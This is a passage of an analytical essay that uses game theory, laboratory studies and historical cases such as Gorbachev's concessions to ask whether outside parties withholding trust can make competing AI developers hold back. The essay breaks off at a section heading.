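# Can conditional trust make competing AI developers hold back?

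## What restraint, race pressure and conditional trust mean

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, capital and researchers. Any of them could move more slowly and spend longer on safety, but its rivals might not do the same. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Three days later, Olson (2026) argued in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that little would happen quickly because hardly anyone trusted the companies. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, the likely outside evaluators had ties to the firms they would evaluate, and a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

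Distrust of this kind might be useful, because someone whose trust a developer wants could withhold it until the developer gives something up. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, tried a crude version of this that same Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they bind. Does a demand like that give a developer any reason to hold back, when its rivals gain by racing and outsiders can misjudge what it does?

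Restraint means giving up speed or capability that a developer could have had, for the sake of safety. It doesn't have to mean stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), quotes him on slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Restraint is hard to judge from outside because it is measured against what the developer could have done, which outsiders rarely see. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This may reflect a lack of restraint, but the figure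 doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have gone if it had held nothing back.

Race pressure is how much a developer gains by racing instead of holding back, given what its rivals do. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### Who can withhold trust

An outside party is anyone other than the developers who can give or withhold trust that a developer values. An outside party that also checks the developer's conduct is a verifier.

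Customers can refuse to buy, or pay less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that this disciplines companies in most industries so long as buyers can tell how safe a product is, and that buyers of advanced AI mostly cannot. A government can withhold contracts, permission to release a model, or lighter rules. Amodei has proposed letting an agency block or pull models that pose unacceptable risk, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A chip supplier could hold back early access to its newest hardware, an option Askell and colleagues also list. An evaluator can withhold a clean report, but the report is useful only to the extent that other people trust the evaluator, and Olson notes that sceptics already reject METR because of its links with Anthropic.

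A rival government, by contrast, can offer not to respond with hostility. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a state that watches an adversary build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) and expects to end up at the adversary's mercy. Such a state might steal the model, launch cyberattacks, or risk a limited strike on the data centres. It would have much less reason to do any of this if it believed the project had stopped.

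In every case, how much the developer values the trust limits what the outside party can ask for. A buyer that accounts for a thousandth of a developer's sales has very little to bargain with, however firm it is.

### Two games between developers

Two small games show what trust among developers can and cannot do. In both, developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and differences matter.

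The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 each they would get if both held back.

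The second is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. It differs from the first only in that a developer that races alone gets 3 instead of 5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

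Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability p. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is greater than two thirds. Evidence that raises p from 50% to 80% therefore changes A's choice, even though the payoffs stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which is greater than 4p for every p from 0 to 1. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, racing is worth one point more.

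Askell and colleagues state the condition in general. Let a be the payoff from mutual restraint, b from holding back alone, c from racing alone and d from mutual racing. Holding back is rational when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, as in the stag hunt, this rearranges to p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]. They use the inequality to identify five changes that favour cooperation. One is greater confidence in the other side. The other four are changes to payoffs: a larger benefit from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse outcome when both sides race. In a prisoner's dilemma, greater confidence has no effect unless at least one of these payoffs also changes.

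Payoffs do change in practice. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first to market, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and buyers make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They argue that these forces are weaker in AI.

### Which game describes AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoffs in the first table don't fit states racing to superintelligence. Many models of AI races assume such payoffs, under which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman start from two premises held by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and want above all to survive. They derive three dangers from these premises. First, rivals would have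 reason to attack the project before it was finished. Second, a system able to overwhelm any military would be an existential threat if its owner lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Third, the few people in command would hold enormous power over their own country. A state that won the race would still face all three dangers, so each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game.

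They therefore argue that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. Each side holds back as long as the probability that the other will do the same stays above a critical level. Their printed payoff table appears to have swapped the two outcomes in which only one side races, since it makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With those outcomes switched back, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, and the critical level is one in nine.

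The critical level is low largely because a lone racer gets only 2. Katzke and Futerman say that the level falls as the gap widens between mutual restraint and mutual racing, but a wide gap isn't enough to keep it low. If mutual restraint is still worth 10 and mutual racing 1, but a lone racer gets 9, the critical level rises to one half. If a lone racer gets 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, however bad mutual racing is. The argument therefore works only if winning is dangerous for the winner, which is a stronger claim than that races are dangerous. One of their own illustrations shows how close the decision can be. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it counts the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds, and it would hold back only if it put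 the chance of China building one below 10%.

The case is weaker still for companies. A firm is unlikely to face a military attack for winning market share, and Askell and colleagues stress that much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who are neither its maker nor its customers. Both facts raise the payoff from racing while others hold back. Cheating is less attractive when developers deal with each other repeatedly, because their rivals can retaliate, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round, and Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. It is therefore safer to assume that commercial developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

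The developers may be playing different games. A company that thinks the danger is slight sees a large prize in racing alone, while a more cautious competitor sees a poor one. If the cautious company knows this about its rival, it has reason to race too. Public endorsements of a slower pace do little to show which game a developer is playing, because in both tables every developer prefers 4 each to 2 each and could sincerely say that it would like everyone to slow down.

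### The trust threshold

The outside party faces its own version of the choice. Call g the amount it gains, compared with refusing, when it trusts a developer that is holding back, and l the amount it loses, again compared with refusing, when it trusts one that is racing. If the probability of restraint is p, trusting is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average and refusing is worth nothing. Trusting is the better choice when

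p ≥ l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of restraint at which trusting beats refusing. It has the same form as the developers' condition in the stag hunt, with g in place of a − c and l in place of d − b.

The threshold differs greatly between outside parties. A business customer that would gain 3 from a well-behaved supplier and lose 1 to a reckless one has a threshold of 25%. A regulator that would gain 1 and lose 19, because it answers for harm to the public, has a threshold of 95%. If both think a developer is 60% likely to be holding back, the customer is right to sign and the regulator is right to refuse. This is one way a company can attract very large investments while its critics call it untrustworthy.

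### Belief, reliance and reduced checking

The word "trust" has at least three meanings here. As a belief, trust is the probability p, which is what Askell and colleagues mean when they list high trust among their five factors. Trust can also be an act of reliance, as when the outside party buys the product, signs the contract, relaxes the rule or calls off the hostile response. Finally, it can mean reduced checking, as when an inspector visits once a year instead of every month.

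Confidence, reliance and checking often don't go together. A small firm may doubt its AI supplier but rely on it because it has no alternative. A regulator may be fairly confident in a developer and still inspect it. More checking can also make reliance easier, because a verifier that notices racing early can withdraw before it suffers the whole loss. If that cuts the loss l from 4 to 1 while g stays at 1, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, before accounting for the cost of the checks. Amodei's plan takes a similar approach. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and hopes this will give other people grounds to believe its promises.

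Reliance is the sense of trust that matters most for incentives, because a developer gains nothing from a favourable opinion that never leads to a sale, a permit or less tension at a border.

### What makes trust conditional

Conditional trust is a policy of relying on a developer only after it makes a concession or passes a check, and of withdrawing that trust if it fails one. A concession is an act of restraint or openness that outsiders can see and that requires the developer to give something up, such as letting evaluators into its building.

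The prisoner's dilemma above shows how the policy can work. Suppose the outside party can see without error which developers are holding back, trusts only those, and its trust is worth 1.5 to each of them. Restraint now yields 5.5 against a rival that holds back, while racing still yields 5. Against a rival that races, restraint yields 1.5 and racing yields 2. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If the trust were worth more than 2, restraint would yield more than racing whatever the rival did, and the developers would no longer need to trust each other.

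Unconditional trust doesn't make developers hold back, because it adds 1.5 to every payoff in the table and leaves racing with the same advantage. Permanent distrust adds nothing to any payoff, and a developer that expects suspicion whatever it does loses no trust by racing. Developers have to gain trust by holding back and lose it by racing. Sacks's dare addressed only racing. He said what he would conclude if the companies failed to slow down, but offered them nothing if they did. Developers also have to be able to regain trust after a lapse. Askell and colleagues observe that some forgiveness can keep an error or a misreading from starting a spiral of mutual distrust.

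Plain punishment is harder to distinguish from conditional trust, since a fine of 1.5 on racing would change the developer's comparison by the same amount. The two differ for the outside party. Imposing a fine takes legal authority and usually some resources, and a company can be fined for past conduct even when everyone expects it to behave well from now on. A customer can't fine anyone, but when its estimate of restraint is below its threshold, its best choice is already not to buy, and the developer still loses the sale.

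## When a concession shows that a developer prefers restraint

A regulator that refuses to rely on a developer needs a way to tell when it should start. A developer that intends to race can also endorse a slower pace, so a developer's concessions may be better evidence than its statements, but only if one that prefers racing would be less willing to make the same concessions. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem for decades, since governments also have to judge whether a rival is frightened or predatory. Much of their recent work builds on a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd.

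### Kydd's two-round game

In a security dilemma, two states may both want only to be safe, yet each arms because it can't rule out that the other wants to expand. Each is then alarmed by the other's weapons. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how such states could reassure each other.

Each player in the game is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy player would rather return the other's cooperation than exploit it, as in the assurance game. An untrustworthy player would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Players know their own type, but have only an estimate, p, of the probability that the other is trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game with these payoffs:

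| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Trustworthy player defects | 1 | 0 |
| Untrustworthy player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Untrustworthy player defects | 2 | 0 |

The two players play two rounds. After the first, each sees what the other did and revises its estimate. The second-round payoffs are those in the table, and the first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a factor s. If s is 0.5, for example, the first-round payoffs are half as large.

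An untrustworthy player can pose as a trustworthy one by cooperating in the first round. This lowers its payoff by s whatever the other player does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 against a cooperator and −1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the other player is trustworthy and is deceived, it will cooperate in the second round, and the untrustworthy player will defect and get 2. The probability of this is p, so posing is worthwhile when s is less than 2p.

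A trustworthy player also stands to gain 2p from being believed, since it values mutual cooperation in the second round at 2. But it loses less by cooperating in the first round. Like the impostor, it loses s against a defector, but it gains s against a cooperator because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player. Its average loss is s(1 − p) − sp, or s(1 − 2p), and it should cooperate if this is less than 2p.

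When p is below one half, there is therefore a range of first-round stakes at which trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy ones don't:

2p < s < 2p / (1 − 2p).

When p is one half or more, only the lower limit applies. Game theorists call the outcome inside this range a separating equilibrium. Nobody gains by changing plan alone, and the two types behave differently, so one act of cooperation is a separating signal that reveals the player's type.

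Kydd argues that, in general, reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They can be more willing even if they fear being cheated just as much. In the table, being cheated leaves both types with −1, and the untrustworthy player is less willing to cooperate only because cooperating also means giving up the chance to cheat.

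Such an act is usually called a costly signal, which is a little misleading. A trustworthy player that cooperates with another trustworthy player comes out ahead even in the first round, so it accepts a risk rather than a certain loss. Burning money would not work as a signal here. If each player could pay a fixed sum to be believed, both types would weigh that sum against the same 2p, so either both would pay or neither would.

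### Too cheap to inform and too dear to make

The limits on s depend heavily on how much trust there is to begin with. With the payoffs above they are:

| Initial estimate that the other is trustworthy | Untrustworthy players also cooperate if s is below | Trustworthy players also refuse if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

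Below the lower limit, a concession gives up so little that untrustworthy players will sometimes or always make it too. If p is above one half, trustworthy players are confident enough to cooperate in the second round without any evidence, so both types cooperate in the first. This is called pooling, and nobody learns which type the other player is. The untrustworthy players then cheat in the second round, when the stakes are higher. If p is below one half, trustworthy players need some evidence before they will cooperate, and untrustworthy players pose as trustworthy only part of the time. A concession is then some evidence that a player is trustworthy, but not proof.

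Above the upper limit, a concession sacrifices too much, so both types defect. Even two players that would gladly have cooperated then compete in both rounds.

Kydd drew an optimistic conclusion from this. In his 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, he writes that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they choose the right signals. This is true in the model, but the range of signals that work can be narrow. The table shows that at an initial estimate of 10%, the first stake must be between 20% and 25% of the second. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that governments can often find a signal in such a narrow range.

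The case of an outside party and an AI developer is simpler, because usually only the developer has to prove anything. Suppose the outside party's trust is worth V to the developer. A concession shows that a developer prefers restraint if such a developer would lose less than V by making it, while one that prefers racing would lose more than V. For example, any developer that lets evaluators into its building gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that skips safety tests also risks exposure. If the total loss is 1 for a developer that prefers restraint and 2 for one that prefers racing, and trust is worth 1.5, only developers that prefer restraint will let evaluators in.

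Now suppose the outside party doubles its reward to 3. Both types let the evaluators in, so letting them in no longer distinguishes the two types. An outside party that offers more therefore has to ask for more, unless the concession also changes what the developer will want to do later.

### From a concession to a probability

Developers of the same type still differ in their costs, so in practice a concession will rarely separate them completely. The useful question is how much more often it comes from developers that prefer restraint. If a share h of them would make it, and a share r of the others, Bayes' rule gives the revised estimate after a concession:

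ph / [ph + (1 − p)r].

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 300 prefer restraint, so p is 0.3. The outside party can ask for an easy concession, such as signing a statement of principles, or a harder one, such as delaying a model until evaluators finish assessing it. The shares below are invented.

| Concession | Made by developers that prefer restraint | Made by the others | Estimate if made | Estimate if refused |
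|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Dearer | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |

Of the 480 developers that make the easier concession, 270 (56%) prefer restraint, compared with 240 of the 275 (87%) that make the harder one. An outside party with a trust threshold of 60% should therefore keep refusing to trust a developer after the easier concession but trust it after the harder one.

The difference is large enough to turn a loss into a gain. The outside party would have a 60% threshold if, for example, it gained 2 by trusting a developer that holds back and lost 3 by trusting one that races. If developers act as they prefer, it would then lose an average of 0.09 per developer, across all 1,000 developers, by trusting everyone that makes the smaller concession. It would gain an average of 0.375 by trusting only those that make the larger one.

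How far the estimate moves depends on the ratio of h to r, which is 3 for the easier concession and 16 for the harder one. Moving from 30% to 60% takes a ratio of 3.5. The regulator in the earlier example, with a threshold of 95%, would need a ratio above 44, so neither concession would satisfy it. The easier concession is a good enough test for the customer with a threshold of 25%. That customer would have bought at 30% anyway, but it should stop buying from a developer that refuses even the easier concession, since its estimate would fall to 6%.

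The drawback of asking for more is that 60 of the 300 developers that prefer restraint refuse the more demanding concession, and the outside party will mistake them for racers. If a concession were so demanding that only 2% of the developers that prefer restraint and 0.1% of the others would make it, the estimated probability of preferring restraint would rise to 90% for a developer that made it. But the outside party would fail to recognise 294 of the 300.

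The weak point is r, the share of race-preferring developers that would make a given concession to win trust. Nobody has measured it, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If r were 25% instead of 5% for the more demanding concession, the estimate would reach only 58% and the outside party should still refuse.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money in 18 sessions at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and gave each a type. Players learned their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a trustworthy player could earn $1 from mutual cooperation, $0.67 from cheating a cooperator, $0.33 from mutual defection and nothing if cheated. An untrustworthy player could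 earn $0.67 from mutual cooperation and $1 from cheating a cooperator, with the other payoffs the same.

First-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a $0.50 prize, and said how sure they were.

The players responded to the stakes much as Kydd's reasoning would suggest. Both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes rose, but untrustworthy players stopped cooperating at lower stakes. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stake and nearly 85% at the highest. Cooperation at the lowest stake was therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness, since the three starting odds that a player was trustworthy average 50%. A partner's cooperation raised players' trust more when the stakes had been higher. Because higher stakes made cooperation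 more informative but less common, pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round with middling stakes.

Trustworthy players cooperated with each other far less often than the model predicts, though. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and odds, it predicts that every pair of them will cooperate in the second round. With all the starting odds taken together, the highest rate for any first-round stake was just over 40%. Even with the odds at two thirds, the rate peaked at 54%. With the odds at one third, 60% to 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Low initial trust therefore reduced cooperation more than Kydd's optimistic conclusion implies.

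Some of this was excessive pessimism. In conditions where a trustworthy player should have cooperated in the first round, given how other players actually behaved, 43.4% of choices were defections. With the odds at two thirds and a first stake of 0.6, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting earned $0.65. Trustworthy players who defected in conditions where cooperating was the better choice also judged their partners less accurately. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated, and a partner's cooperation raised their estimate by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who cooperated.

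Yoder and Haynes studied students, so their results may not carry over to companies and regulators. They argue that officials are probably more practised at such decisions, so if even students respond to the stakes in the right direction, officials should too. The same argument weakens their more pessimistic finding, because officials might come closer to the predicted rates of cooperation. They add that many of the students were majors in a highly ranked economics programme and may have been unusually good at seeing the incentives.

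A bigger difference is that the students knew the odds. No one can tell a regulator that one developer in three prefers restraint, so it has to guess both that share and how readily the other developers would pretend to prefer it. Firms also decide through boards, lawyers and investors, who may correct one person's pessimism or add their own. The direction of the effects is therefore a safer guide to AI companies than the 40% and 54% figures, which should not be used as forecasts.

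### Audiences that do not want to believe

The students had no prior quarrel with their partners. But people already have strong opinions about AI companies, and those who dislike a company may see its concessions quite differently.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

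This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule would imply if everyone read the concession the same way. After a concession with a likelihood ratio of 16, like the costlier one above, a doubter who starts at 10% should rise to 64%, while a believer who starts at 90% can rise only to 99%. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

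But doubters may have a rational reason to respond weakly, because they may believe that developers that prefer racing pretend more often. Someone who starts out 30% confident that a developer prefers restraint, and thinks that half of the developers that prefer racing would make the larger concession, should end up at 41%, not 87%. To persuade doubters, a developer would have to choose a concession that they agree a racing company would hate to make.

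Surveys can show how voters or customers might react to a concession, and so what pressure they might put on a regulator. They are weaker evidence of how an inspector would react, whose job is to read test results and who may be held responsible for a mistake. Surveys also can't show whether a company would make the concession, because respondents don't have to give anything up.

### Small steps

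When distrust makes a large concession too risky, rivals can start with small ones. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States do this with the Soviet Union. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of modest concessions and makes each one on schedule, in a form the other side can check. It invites the other side to respond in kind but doesn't make the early steps depend on a response. It keeps enough strength to defend itself throughout, and takes larger steps only as the other side reciprocates.

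An AI developer could do something similar by announcing that it will open one finished model to evaluators in January, an unfinished one in March and its training records in June. Because the schedule is announced beforehand, outsiders can see that no scandal or threat forced the later steps.

*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss the other side's cooperative signals, and that either unilateral concessions or step-by-step agreements can overcome this distrust. A step-by-step agreement lets each side test the other's good faith at limited risk. Unilateral concessions are useful when distrust is too deep for negotiations to begin.

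Small steps are also easy for pretenders to imitate. Two small concessions, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the estimate from 30% to 79% if they were independent pieces of evidence, but they probably aren't. A developer that signs one statement of principles for show will sign the next one too. If exactly the same developers make every concession, the estimate stays at 56% however many they make. A series of concessions is informative only if more of the pretenders would drop out at later steps. GRIT can meet this condition because its steps grow, but a developer that repeats the same comfortable gesture every few months adds very little evidence.

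### Gorbachev and the use of large gestures

Kydd discusses his model in the context of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, when relations with the United States were very poor. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear missiles and allow intrusive inspections. In mid-1988 Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, said in Moscow that he no longer thought of it that way. The Soviet concessions meet Kydd's condition because a state bent on expansion would have found it harder to give up the missiles and the secrecy than a state that wanted security.

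However, the order of events fits poorly with the advice to start small. Some of Gorbachev's boldest early moves were at home. He released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. He also loosened censorship and allowed some private enterprise. American officials took these reforms as evidence that he was changing the system, and several had begun to do so before the missile treaty.

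Recent theory explains why domestic policy can work as a signal when trust is very low. The payoff from scrapping missiles depends on what the rival does, because a state that disarms alone may leave itself exposed, while the payoff from freeing dissidents depends mostly on whether the government wants a freer country. Let β be the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on the rival, and suppose that a trustworthy state gets 1 from mutual cooperation, −0.9 from being exploited and −0.1 from exploiting the other. If its rival exploits it, reform is worth β − 0.9(1 − β), and refusing to reform is worth −0.1β. The two are equal when β is 0.45. Above that level, a trustworthy state should reform even if it is certain that its rival will exploit it, so it should be willing to make a gesture of any size.

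A developer also has one less excuse for refusing a concession when the burden of making it doesn't depend on its rivals. If it refuses to delay a model, it can say, perhaps honestly, that competitors would overtake it. It would have trouble saying this about protecting employees who report safety problems, because the burden of that protection is about the same whatever competitors do. Refusing to protect them therefore reveals more about the developer's own preferences than refusing to delay a model does.

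A domestic policy is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy actor would dislike it. Governments with very different foreign aims can favour the same land reform, for example. Similarly, a developer may guard its models closely against theft because it fears their misuse, or only because it wants to keep its commercial secrets, so good security doesn't show which motive it has. Protection for employees who report problems should be better evidence, since a company that cuts corners has more for them to report.

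### When a concession looks like weakness

Gorbachev's concessions could also have had an economic motive. The arms race was expensive and the Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a leader who still hoped to expand might have made concessions to gain time. If so, the treaty and the reforms were better evidence of economic strain than of Soviet aims.

The same doubt applies to a developer that slows down when it is short of chips or money. Suppose half of the developers that prefer racing are in this position, and half of those would make the larger concession because they have little to lose. The share of racers making it rises from 5% to 27.5%, and the outside party's estimate that a developer making it prefers restraint falls from 87% to 55%, so the same concession no longer meets a 60% threshold. A concession is more convincing when the developer could clearly have kept going, but this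 is difficult for outsiders to establish.

Looking weak can also lead the outside party to press for more instead of giving the trust it offered. A developer that expects this won't make the first concession, even if it prefers restraint. Osgood's rule that the conceding side keeps its defences is partly an answer to this worry. The outside party can help too, by saying beforehand what it will give in return and then giving it.

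### Reassurance after an alarm

The players in Kydd's model have no history with each other. But an AI developer will often have to reassure people just after an accident or a broken promise, when they have reason to fear the worst. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) analyses a theoretical model of this situation, but does not test it on data.

Two groups meet in every period, each represented by one person. A group is either normal and prefers peace if it expects peace, or bad and always fights. Each person remembers only whether the other group seemed to fight last time, and that impression is sometimes wrong. Before they act, the older person can give something up to send the younger a private reassurance.

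In the equilibrium Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, normal senders never give anything up to reassure the receiver after a peaceful memory, but sometimes do after an alarming one. Bad groups imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided about whether to cooperate. If peace is worth 1, the most a normal sender will give up equals the probability that the receiver's group is normal. A sender that puts this at 30% will give up no more than 0.3, because a bad receiver would fight anyway. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has little reason to make a large concession to critics who it believes will never accept one. Alarm can therefore reduce what a developer will give up to reassure outsiders just when they want more reassurance.

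Private reassurance prevents some conflicts between normal groups but doesn't shorten those that begin. These conflicts end only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one, so they last 20 periods on average if the error rate is 5%.

Publicity changes this because, when a reassurance leaks, all later players know whether peace followed it. One public success or failure can lead them all to expect the same result and so bring it about. Lasting peace and lasting conflict are both possible under the same conditions. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also argue that public failures make conflicts longer, but the proof is doubtful because it relies on a normal sender offering a reassurance that gives up little and then attacking. A receiver who foresaw the attack would have no reason to cooperate.

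They recommend public pledges where audiences can agree to treat one success as a fresh start, and private channels otherwise. A developer recovering from an accident may find private channels hard to use. It can show its records to a regulator in private, but its customers will learn nothing from that unless the regulator tells them, and they will then have to decide whether to trust the regulator.

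## When a concession binds what a developer does later

Even if a concession convinces a regulator that a developer prefers restraint now, the regulator still has to worry about what the developer will do in two years, with a far more capable model and perhaps a different chief executive. A concession can ease that worry too, if it changes what the developer stands to gain or lose later.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with distinguishing signals from commitments, which scholars of international relations had often confused. A signal reveals what somebody already wants, while a commitment changes what it will be in their interest to do. A concession can be one without being the other. A developer that spends a year's profit on safety research may reveal a good deal about its priorities, yet it can still race the year after. If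 a developer signs an agreement under which racing would forfeit ten years' profit, it will probably hold back whatever its priorities are, so its signature reveals little about them.

A developer whose systems were far ahead of everyone else's might no longer care whether regulators or customers trusted it. Commitment matters most in that case, because a developer that intended to race could make every concession anyone asked for until it got that far ahead. Its promises would protect outsiders only if breaking them would still harm the developer after it had won.

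### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costs by when they fall and whether they depend on what the sender does afterwards.

| | Falls whatever the developer does later | Depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Falls later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

A concession is a sunk cost if the developer can't recover what it gave up, whatever it does later. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling the six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic won't get those weeks back, whether it races or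 holds back in February.

An installment cost is one that the developer bears in the future, again whatever it does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20%. OpenAI will bear that cost for as long as it runs the monitoring, but it could stop. Quek points out that an installment cost may need to be backed by a separate penalty to be believable if the sender can stop paying.

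A developer binds itself when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks a promise. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If it broke this promise, it would lose some of its reputation.

With a reducible cost, the developer pays now and recovers the money by keeping its promise. The simplest example is a deposit with a third party. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the looser example of investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret. A company may recoup that investment over time.

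It is often hard to tell how much a developer gives up by making a concession. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and this made up for some of the lost time. The company also used the weeks to improve its security, which it might have wanted to do anyway. Altman and Quek (2024) raise a similar doubt about states, concluding that much behaviour that looks like burning money to show resolve may have other explanations, such as paying early for something the state would have needed later.

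Quek tested how observers react to each kind of cost. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale on which 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
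|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low cost level, only a reducible cost made the threat more believable. A high installment cost didn't clearly make it more believable than no cost did. Comparing the rows is risky because the ratings at zero cost already range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone may have affected them. The participants were also members of the public judging a threat, whereas a regulator would be judging a promise to hold back. Officials may respond to such signals much as the public does, though. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both sunk costs and tied hands influenced members of Israel's parliament as well as the public.

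A payment may convince others but still be too small to bind the developer that makes it. Quek's participants found a small recoverable payment convincing, but a developer that could gain ten times as much by racing would give up the payment and race.

### Why an aggressive state copies some concessions

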